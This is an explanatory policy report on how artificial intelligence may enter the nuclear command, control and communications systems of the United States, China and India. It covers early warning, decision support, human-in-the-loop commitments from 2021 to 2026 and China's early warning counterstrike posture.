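# Artificial intelligence in the nuclear postures and doctrines of China, India and the United States

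## How nuclear command works and where AI can enter it

China, India and the United States, three of the nine states with nuclear weapons, have all said publicly that humans will decide whether to use those weapons. All three are also working artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Both the pledges and the adoption of AI bear on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, communication links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its forces. Software already does much of the work before and after a leader's decision, so the value of a promise of human control depends on which of those other steps it covers.

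### What a state says, plans and owns

A state's nuclear posture is the size, readiness and arrangement of its nuclear forces, together with the policy that governs them. Its nuclear doctrine is its principles on when and how it would use those forces, and its declaratory policy is what it says publicly on the subject. In theory, these form a hierarchy with doctrine at the top. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) describe doctrine as the goals and missions that determine a state's force structure, declaratory policy and diplomacy.

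In practice, a state's nuclear posture and its declared doctrine differ, mostly for ordinary reasons. War plans are secret, while officials write public statements for allies, rivals and voters. Weapons take decades to build and outlast the governments that ordered them. Governments can also easily drop a pledge that no treaty backs. Kristensen and Korda point out that the United States promised in 1992 not to develop a new nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile and is now developing one.

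In November 2025 China's government repeated its old pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In recent years it has also put quick-launching solid-fuelled missiles into silos, and satellites into orbit to watch for enemy launches. The US Department of Defense infers that China plans to fire back before incoming warheads land. The hardware does not prove this, since a state worried only about surviving a surprise attack might buy much the same things. But it does give Chinese leaders that option, which they lacked before, whatever their stated policy.

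### The chain from warning to ceasefire

Most public knowledge of NC3 concerns the American system. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out, stopping or disabling nuclear operations) and force management (keeping crews and weapons ready).

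A nuclear command system has to meet what the US military calls the always/never requirement, which is that weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. These goals conflict. Keeping crews on alert and warheads fitted to missiles makes an ordered launch more certain, but it also removes obstacles to a mistaken one. Locks, two-person rules and separate warhead stores make a mistaken launch harder, but they also make an ordered one less certain.

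*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as simpler, with little Cold War hardware to replace, and India's as centralised and close to its political leaders. Despite these differences, the sequence of tasks is much the same in any state, and AI could in principle do some of the work at nearly every step.

Nuclear command begins with detection. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), in 1957, could already reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast takes less time. An AI system trained on sensor records might distinguish a real launch from background events faster than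 present software does. Before any launch, it could also search satellite images and intercepted signals for signs that an adversary is readying its forces, though such signs are much weaker evidence than a rocket plume.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way and what it is aimed at. The US system draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Software calculates each missile's track, probable point of impact and time to target, and analysts compare the result with intelligence files. Saltini and colleagues expect warning to be one of the two main uses of AI in NC3. It would fuse many sensor feeds into one picture, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. However, two sensors are more reliable than one because they fail separately. If a single trained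 model interprets both feeds, a flaw in the model can corrupt both readings at once, so the second confirmation is weaker evidence than it appears.

Some doubts would remain even if detection were perfect. China's DF-26 missile is dual-capable, meaning it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 300 launchers for it and only 100 nuclear warheads. A system could identify an incoming DF-26 with certainty and still not reveal which type of warhead it carried.

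The officers on watch then bring the leader and senior advisers into a conference. In the United States, this can run through the Pentagon's command centre, the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Command (which is responsible for US nuclear forces), or an aircraft built to serve as a flying command post if the ground sites are destroyed. AI would have a modest-looking role here, producing summaries, translations, maps and dashboards, but its summaries would also determine what the leader does not see.

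The next step is choosing among options, most of which planners will have prepared long before. Software in US command centres already lays out choices and their consequences for leaders who have only minutes. This is usually called decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or ranks information and options for a human decision-maker. A newer idea is adaptive targeting, in which an AI system would keep revising the list of targets and strike options as intelligence arrived, perhaps moving a newly found missile launcher up the list. Saltini and colleagues assume that experienced officers would review each change before anyone acted on it.

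Every official promise about AI centres on the decision to authorise a strike. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president. A machine could take over this step too. Even a system with a single rule could do it, such as one that launches if contact with the capital fails while sensors register nuclear explosions. Nuclear planners use the term "fail-deadly" for components that treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack and may trigger an automatic response.

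Once the leader has decided, the order travels as an encrypted message that crews can authenticate. Software already composes these messages. They go out by several routes because an attacker will try to cut off communications: satellites, land lines, relay aircraft, and very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world, whose signals penetrate seawater far enough to reach submarines. AI could find the surviving routes and work around jamming faster than a human operator. This is supporting infrastructure, but a forged order would have to pass through it just as a real one does.

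Crews in silos, submarines and bombers then carry out the order. Two people must act together, and electronic locks require a code. Automated systems already report which forces are ready. AI could also predict which parts are about to fail, or prepare the technical data for firing.

The last task is stopping a nuclear exchange. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described the job of NC3 as knowing when to shoot, that the order is authentic and when to stop. To end an exchange, a government has to learn what its strikes hit, reach its own forces and talk to the enemy, probably over a damaged network. AI could help it learn what its strikes hit faster by comparing satellite images with readings from sensors that register detonations.

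It is unclear how much of this happens today, because the American system is largely classified. Saltini and colleagues inferred many of these uses from public documents. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now clearly contributes to many NC3 systems, but they make a more cautious assumption than Saltini and colleagues about how it is used. They assume that its main role is in support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in launch authority, targeting or crisis decision support. Whatever its role today, AI could enter through modernisation, since each replacement of an old system is a chance to add newer software. The Congressional Budget Office, which prices programmes for the US Congress, estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising American NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years.

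### Automation old and new

Whether nuclear command uses AI depends heavily on how AI is defined. In 2020, SIPRI researchers described it as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that previously only human thought could solve. They also noted that what the term covers changes over time, because people start calling a technique software instead of AI once it is widely used.

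Nuclear forces have had automation in this wide sense since the 1950s. The American Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) connected early-warning systems with the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles, over one of the first computer networks. Such systems are rule-based, meaning they apply instructions that people wrote. For instance, a system raises an alert if a heat signature passes a set threshold. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the rules beforehand and trace why an alarm went off. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile early warning relies on rule-based systems, which pass their findings to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose logic they could follow and verify.

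A machine learning program derives rules from examples, adjusting itself until its outputs fit them. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, works well on images and signals, where hand-written rules work badly. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors. The data used to sit in separate systems, and nobody could see all of it together. But machine learning systems work reliably only in conditions like those they were trained on. No state has records of a large nuclear attack to use as training data, so developers would have to rely on tests and simulations.

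Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. A headquarters might use one to condense intelligence reports or draft courses of action. Its answers to the same question can vary, and they can be wrong even when they read well. AI agents are systems, now usually built around such a model, that pursue a goal through many steps and operate other software. Mishra and Reiner expected in 2025 that within four or five years teams of agents would be able to generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds. Someone has to check the steps an agent took as well as its answer.

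These distinctions matter when reading official statements, because an official who says AI has been part of NC3 for decades and another who says it has no place there may be talking about the same equipment.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an automated action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action until a person authorises it. For example, software that detects an apparent missile launch would recommend an alert and wait for an officer to approve it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the software would send the alert unless the officer cancelled it in time. With a human out of the loop, the software would send the alert and nobody would be in a position to intervene.

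Phrases such as "human in the loop" describe single actions better than whole systems. In the American NC3 system, warning software generates an alert automatically once readings from independent sensors cross set thresholds, but the president decides on any launch. Cortino and Murphy use "human in the loop" narrowly, for the principle that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on the use of lethal force. Others also apply the phrase to earlier steps, so a government's promise to keep a human in the loop conveys little unless it specifies which steps it covers. The phrase also sets no standard for the decision itself, so a leader with a few minutes, one source of information and one recommended option still counts as being in the loop.

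### First use, second strike and launch on warning

No first use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a specified kind of attack, usually a nuclear one. A state that intends to keep this pledge must be prepared to be attacked first, so it relies on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that can survive the attack, which is why states put missiles on submarines, and enough surviving NC3 to order the retaliation.

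A state can also avoid losing its forces by launching on warning, which means firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the attack lands. The pressure to do so rises when an enemy can put several warheads on each missile, because one such missile may threaten the missiles in as many as ten silos, and leaders may fear losing weapons they do not use. Launching on warning gives leaders less time to decide. The US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China's satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Leaders would then have only the rest of the missile's flight to decide whether to fire.

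A state can launch on warning without breaking the letter of a no-first-use pledge, since the enemy has already fired. But if the warning is false, the retaliation is a first strike. If a state combined the two policies, its pledge would be only as reliable as its warning system, and warning is one of the areas where AI is most likely to be used.

The table summarizes each state's basic position. The warhead numbers are estimates by Kristensen and Korda for January 2026 and exclude retired weapons awaiting dismantling.

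| State | Warheads | First use | Usual readiness | Who may authorise use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700, of which 1,770 deployed | Keeps the option open | Holds many missiles on high alert | The president |
| China | 620, of which perhaps 34 deployed | Pledges never to use them first | Keeps most warheads apart from launchers | The top leadership, probably through the Central Military Commission; procedure unpublished |
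| India | 190, of which perhaps 12 deployed | Pledges no first use, but reserves a nuclear reply to a major chemical or biological attack | Keeps most warheads apart from launchers | The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister |

The small figures for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are the least certain in the table. They are based on signs such as submarine patrols and, for India, also on missiles now sealed in canisters, which suggests that some carry their warheads in peacetime. The difference in stockpile size is much more certain. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), it will have about a quarter of the present US stockpile.

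The three states are worth comparing because the most open of them also has the most permissive policy on first use. The United States publishes posture reviews, budgets and congressional testimony about its NC3, and it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first. China and India both pledge no first use but publish little about how their command systems work, so outsiders have to take their pledges mostly on trust.

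## The United States: AI may inform the president, and a human must decide

Only the president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons or order that use to end, and nobody else has to agree. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* gives two reasons for this arrangement, known as sole authority: it keeps the armed forces under civilian control, and it lets the country answer an attack in time. Correll, nominated in 2025 to lead Strategic Command, told the senators that the president should keep this power. US policy on AI starts from the same arrangement. AI may help to prepare the president's decision and to carry it out, but the Biden and Trump administrations have both promised that it will not make the decision.

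### How advice and orders travel

The secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's highest-ranking officer) and senior commanders advise the president. Much of their advice rests on work done at Strategic Command. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes how Strategic Command and other commands nominate, vet and select the enemy facilities that US weapons would strike. Correll told the senators that any recommendation to use strategic forces would probably weigh the president's aims, the state of the forces, the likely effect on American and allied interests, and the consequences of holding back. The commander of NORAD is responsible for warning of air and missile attack, and Space Command manages the sensors.

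Orders travel down the chain of command, which under federal law runs from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the combatant commands, including Strategic Command. Messages normally pass through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who commands no forces. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, looks after the terminals and radios that carry nuclear orders to Air Force crews.

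The president alone makes the decision, but many offices shape what the president knows and which options the president is offered. Sole authority makes human or software errors in any of those offices more dangerous, because a president who has received a bad assessment can give a valid order without convincing a second official.

### The case for AI in nuclear command

The American argument for AI begins with old equipment. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a 1960s-era architecture with many analogue parts, which the Pentagon is only now replacing with digital ones (Hays, 2026). Its first radars watched for Soviet bombers and missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force has since shut the south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021, China tested a weapon that flies part of its route in orbit and could arrive from the south.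 The satellites that detect launches are few and large, and General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets".

Correll described NC3 to the senators as reliable and resilient across the full spectrum of conflict. But the Pentagon is replacing it with a version that will have more satellites in more orbits, more digital links and much more data, along with more openings for hackers. Hays expects AI to help keep such a network working. It could pass the tracking of a missile from one sensor to the next as an enemy jammed or destroyed some of them, and it could draw on allied radars as well as American ones. The satellites due to take over the military's most protected communications in the 2030s will be designed to accommodate AI.

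According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a president would have tens of minutes at best to look at the options and choose, and some options would expire during the discussion. General Cotton, who led Strategic Command until late 2025, said in November 2024 that if a president asked for a way to achieve some aim, he would much rather return with options after a couple of minutes than a couple of hours.

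AI could also help process the volume of data. Cotton spoke of terabytes "that would otherwise hit the floor" because nobody had time to look at them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives more specific examples from early warning. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a broken sensor from odd readings. Detecting broken sensors may be the most valuable of these uses, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

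The strongest form of the argument for AI is that, without it, a hurried officer sees only a fraction of the facts, chosen by older software or by chance. If a better filter identifies a false alarm in its first minute, the president does not have to join a conference about it. If staff can produce options in two minutes with AI's help, the president has longer to consider them. On this view, AI protects the human decision, and keeping it out would leave the president with less information and less time.

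This is persuasive for narrow technical jobs such as rejecting false tracks, because engineers have records of real launches to test against and a person can check the result. It is less persuasive for judging what a launch means because, as Agahi points out, software that detects missiles well may still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. The argument about time also depends on who gets the minutes saved. A headquarters that can offer strike options within two minutes gives a president more time to deliberate, but it also makes a very fast response possible, and advisers may press for one in a crisis.

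### The wording of the promise, 2021 to 2025

American officials already treated human authority over nuclear use as settled policy when they began to write it down with AI in mind. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress set up, urged the government to "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize ...". It also wanted similar commitments from Russia and China. The commissioners worried that letting an AI system authorise a launch could start an unintended nuclear war, and their wording covers only the authorisation.

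The Biden administration promised more, first in a paper it issued with Britain and France in August 2022 for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper committed all three countries to human control and involvement in the critical steps around a nuclear decision. Two months later, in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

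The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, assessment and the preparation of options before a decision, and "executing" extends it to the transmission of orders and the work of the crews afterwards. The review also covers a decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the commission had left out. Its weak point is that it does not list which actions are "critical", so the Pentagon can decide for itself whether, for example, filtering radar tracks is one of them.

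Congress has moved more cautiously. In April and May 2023, members of the House and Senate introduced a bill to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". Congress later passed a softer provision, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy. It declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Hays quotes three ways AI might do so: through the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, or any weakening of the principle that requires "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

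Section 1638 is a statement of policy, not a prohibition. It also differs in scope from the posture review, because Congress concentrated on what happens after a president has decided: whether the order is genuine, whether the weapon works as intended, and whether people carry out the order. The text that Hays and others quote does not mention the information a president receives before deciding. An AI system that drafted a misleading threat assessment would clearly raise a question under the posture review, but much less clearly under section 1638.

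In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began removing Biden's rules on AI. That month he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety, calling it a barrier to American leadership. That order addressed the risk of people using AI to help build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but did not govern nuclear command. Because the Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, Saalman called it unclear whether the 2022 promise still applied, though nobody had explicitly overturned it.

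The best evidence of continuity at the time came from General Cotton's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Cotton repeated the posture review's sentence about the human in the loop word for word, and added that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton treated this promise as a condition for using AI in nuclear command, not a reason to exclude it, and set out a plan for adoption in the same passage. Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and it needed data scientists and better computing platforms to bring AI into what Cotton called the nuclear systems architecture.

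### Judgement for conventional weapons, a loop for nuclear ones

The Pentagon's rule for other weapons is looser. Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and its drafters left that phrase out on purpose.

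Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who took part in the drafting, has explained why. Saalman reports that he objects to "loop" because it suggests a person who oversees a weapon continuously from launch to impact. For many weapons that is close to impossible, for technical and operational reasons. A "fire and forget" missile guides itself once a pilot has released it. A ship's close-in defence gun has seconds to hit an incoming missile, so the crew switches it on in advance and lets it fire automatically. A policy that required a human in the loop in Horowitz's sense would rule out such weapons, which armed forces have used for decades and few people regard as out of control.

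In October 2023, the State Department's International Security Advisory Board urged the United States to resist the phrase "human control", which other governments prefer, because it implies direct supervision up to the moment of impact. The board considered this inconsistent with established practice and with decades of international humanitarian law. In the American view, a person meets the standard by exercising judgement before release, with a good understanding of what the weapon will do and where. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary with the weapon and the situation.

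Nuclear policy still uses the phrase "human in the loop", which Horowitz wants to avoid. According to Saalman, Horowitz explains this by saying that the Pentagon deliberately holds nuclear weapons to a different standard. The objection also has less force for nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so the phrase never meant supervision until impact. It refers to people at the points of warning, decision and transmission. These points are few, involve named officials, and usually have procedures that already require a person to act. Promising to keep a human in the loop is therefore practical for a decision that one president might face once, if ever, though it would be unworkable for thousands of self-guiding munitions.

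The two standards are therefore more similar than their wording suggests, since both rely on human judgement before the weapon is launched. Nuclear policy is stricter because it specifies who decides, covers the steps before and after the decision, and applies "in all cases".

Saalman notes that separate standards for nuclear and conventional weapons could complicate matters for platforms that can carry either. Missile warning has the same problem. Correll told the senators that Strategic Command was working with other commands on the needs of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, including the system that warns of an attack and assesses it. An interceptor is a conventional weapon, so software that helps to aim it needs only appropriate human judgement. If the software's tracks also appear on the screen in a presidential conference, they inform a nuclear decision,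 and the stricter promise applies. The public texts do not specify which standard would govern the design of the shared software.

### What officers want AI to do

Senior officers have been fairly open about how they want to use AI. In 2025 TWZ reported on a panel at which Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, was the most emphatic, warning that a military that ignored AI was "going to lose". Neuman wanted AI to choose the route by which an order travels from the president to the forces. Neuman said that in a war, signals would be moving in many directions and an enemy would have compromised some of the links, so a human operator could not work out which path was fastest and safest.

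Colonel Ryan Rose, who works on military communications at the Space Force's acquisition command, suggested more routine uses for AI, such as predicting equipment failures from past records, planning upgrades so that they do not interrupt service, and identifying trends in cyberattacks. Cotton's list from the previous autumn was similar: faster processing of surveillance data, a quicker picture of the state of US forces, and "human-led" decision-support tools. Cotton also rejected the comparison with *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, saying that Strategic Command had no such machine and never would.

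Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, told the same panel that a human would always decide on nuclear use, "and that human will be the president". This assurance answers the fear that a machine might launch on its own, but it does not settle how much checking other uses of AI need. Neuman's remarks show why that question is hard. Neuman argued that a person must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, which an enemy may have corrupted. Yet Neuman wanted AI to route launch orders precisely because no operator could judge the routes. An operator who cannot evaluate the choice can approve it, or can watch for trouble and intervene, which is closer to being on the loop. TWZ summed up the officers' position as humans "in or at least on the loop". Whether that satisfies the posture review depends on whether choosing a route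 for a launch order counts as a critical action in executing it, and it seems that it does.

Critics say that detailed rules for such cases are missing. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, says that governments collectively have "no agreed definitions, constraints, or guidelines" for AI tools in nuclear operations. It adds that the major nuclear powers are not holding active talks on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice or enforce it. In November 2026, the association's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for security agreements that would turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

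FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects AI to enter American early-warning sensors and decision-support tools before it spreads to other tasks, and calls on the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence office and Strategic Command to develop a risk assessment framework. The dangers it lists are staff who trust a machine too readily, models that make things up, software flaws that an enemy could exploit, and damage to the ability to retaliate after an attack. It may be hard to say who should own such a framework. Hays finds that Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise, but that too many duties still belong to other organisations.

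The Pentagon does have rules for nuclear equipment in general. Satellites that carry nuclear warnings and orders must pass nuclear certification, which Hays describes as a rigorous process to show that a system will do exactly what its designers intend and will add no ambiguity or error to the chain of command. This is a serious safeguard, but it suits equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify in full, which they cannot do for a program that learned from examples. It is also unclear whether a tool that summarises intelligence for a general's staff would count as nuclear equipment and need certification. Classified guidance on AI may exist as well.

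Another criticism concerns actions that come before any nuclear decision. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic in June 2026, Daniel Boguslaw examines "left of launch" operations, which are meant to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. He argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that AI is entering the systems that would predict a launch and find the missiles. The article's tone is alarmed and its evidence circumstantial, but it identifies a real gap. The human-in-the-loop promise applies only to US decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it does not cover a conventional strike on another country's nuclear missiles, even though such a strike might provoke a nuclear response.

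### The position in 2026

In early 2026 the subject came up in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had been the first major AI developer to agree to work on the military's classified networks, and the armed forces used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit "all lawful purposes".

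The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of a nuclear scenario that became part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A defence official said that at a January meeting the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. Both accounts concern shooting down missiles, and in neither did anyone propose that an AI system should launch American nuclear weapons.

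Still, the dispute led reporters to ask about nuclear use, and a senior defence official replied that the department's policy was still to keep a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI". The denial is clear, but it covers less than the 2022 review because it addresses only the decision and not the information behind it. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, immediately objected that the important question was how far AI would influence the human who decides.

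On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon was defending the principle that the government, not a supplier, sets the limits on military AI. If that principle prevails, the promise to keep a human in the loop on nuclear decisions will rest on the government's own declarations and section 1638, without further protection from the terms on which companies sell their models.

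Three months later, the administration gave a fuller answer than it had given reporters. Its national report to the May 2026 NPT Review Conference commits the United States to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The commitment removed most of the doubt Saalman had raised in February. The Trump administration had adopted the core of Biden's policy as its own, including the part about informing the president.

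The 2026 sentence omits a phrase from the 2022 review, which attached a human to "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The omission could strengthen the promise, since the government can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken the promise, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough, whereas the older text required a person at every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, which is the most likely reading, since a drafter shortening the sentence for a diplomatic report would make much the same change.

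The Pentagon continues to adopt AI. In January 2026 Hegseth told the armed forces to embrace AI as if the country were at war. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that Correll, by then head of Strategic Command, told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. If its findings reach a presidential conference, the software will inform the president in the sense of the May 2026 report. The Pentagon will then have to decide whether an analyst must confirm each connection before it is passed up the chain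 of command, or only has the chance to object.

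## China: human control affirmed, command arrangements undisclosed

China has also promised that humans will decide on nuclear use, but outsiders have far less information to check that promise against than they do for the United States. China is building a warning system that could let its leaders retaliate before an attack lands. AI is most useful to leaders who have only minutes to decide, but they also have the least time to question it.

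### From the Central Military Commission to the launch crews

The Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The PLA's Rocket Force operates the country's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. The latest official account of how the commission commands the force is a few lines in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which also restated China's no-first-use pledge. The government describes nuclear command as "highly centralized", with a streamlined process that makes units follow the commission's orders exactly. It adds that strict laws and "reliable technical means" prevent accidental or unauthorised launches.

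The government does not say which members of the commission must agree to a launch, whether Xi could decide alone, who would decide if Xi were dead or out of contact, or how a crew would recognise a genuine order. According to Saalman, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA text on doctrine, covers nuclear posture and deterrence but gives few concrete details about NC3, and most information about NC3 comes from secondary sources.

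One of these is a March 2024 report that Wood, Stone and Corbett wrote for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. As Saalman summarises it, the Rocket Force takes part in conventional campaigns and is joining a joint command structure with the other services. In a nuclear campaign, Wood, Stone and Corbett think orders would "most likely" go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign headquarters, which would save time. The commission's decisions would come from a joint operations centre in Beijing. Lower headquarters have command posts in hardened bunkers, on road vehicles or in aircraft, so that some might survive an attack.

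*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) had earlier described much the same design, in which an automated network lets top leaders skip levels of the chain of command, several separate communication links reach the mobile missiles, and the weapons probably have technical locks. China's first priority was for its top leaders to keep strict control over both putting nuclear forces on alert and using them. Its second was to keep the command system working under attack.

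A short chain has fewer people who could delay or distort an order, and fewer who could notice a problem with it. The word "automated" is not evidence of AI here, because a network can carry orders quickly without software making any decisions.

Wood and colleagues expect China's joint theatre command posts, the regional headquarters that would run a conventional war, to collect and analyse data from the country's radars and warning satellites. If so, warnings pass through the theatre headquarters, although launch orders bypass them. An AI tool that the PLA bought to help theatre staff track aircraft and cruise missiles could then affect what the commission is told about a nuclear attack, even if nobody had classed the tool as nuclear equipment.

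The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military describes an anti-corruption campaign that removed dozens of senior officials from the air force, the navy and the Rocket Force. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) notes that the Pentagon blames corruption in procurement for faults such as malfunctioning missile silo lids. The Pentagon thinks the investigations very likely risk disrupting the forces in the short term. Because of this turnover, a chart of the command structure reveals little about who would advise Xi in a crisis, or how far he would trust them.

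### Why a country that will not strike first wants a faster response

China presents its nuclear policy as the most stable and predictable of any nuclear-weapon state. It says it was compelled to build the bomb to break a nuclear monopoly and resist blackmail. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against states without them. It has not stationed them abroad or extended their protection to allies. It says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security". *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares the white paper with its 1995 and 2005 predecessors and finds these commitments in all three.

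The minimum depends on how much of China's force an enemy could destroy on the ground or shoot down in flight, and China sees that threat growing. In the white paper, it accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute superiority and placing intermediate-range missiles in Asia, and it warns that missile defences are advancing rapidly. It therefore wants a "lean and effective" force with better early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability.

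Most of this follows from no first use, because China would depend on the weapons that survived a first strike and could get past the enemy's defences. Early warning also helps, because it gives mobile launchers time to scatter and leaders time to reach shelter. Rapid response is harder to explain by the pledge. The leaders could take a day to answer an attack if enough missiles would survive it. They need to respond quickly only if they doubt this, or if they expect an enemy to destroy the command system before they can use it. Chinese writers do have such fears about AI-assisted surveillance.

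China also defends its secrecy. The State Council Information Office argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most in present conditions, and that each state should decide what else to disclose. This makes some sense for the weaker side, since revealing where its command posts are would help an enemy target them. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that detailed transparency was "never likely". But outsiders cannot observe intentions, and China could disclose some rules without helping an enemy choose targets, such as whether an alert needs confirmation from a second kind of sensor, or whether software may raise an alert before an officer has looked at the data.

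### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon believes "rapid response" refers to what it calls early warning counterstrike. It describes this as similar to launch on warning, with China firing back before the first incoming warhead explodes.

Large ground-based radars can "probably" confirm an alert from China's infrared satellites, which the Pentagon calls Huoyan-1, and add more data. Korda points out that this would give China two independent kinds of sensor to check against each other, as the United States and Russia have. This is a considerable change from 2019, when Cunningham found that China's early warning was limited to radars on its own territory.

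The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos in its three new fields with solid-fuelled missiles of the DF-31 class, which crews can fire without fuelling them first. In December 2024 the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China, and the launches drew very little public reporting. Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, treats the satellites, silos and launches as parts of one early warning counterstrike posture.

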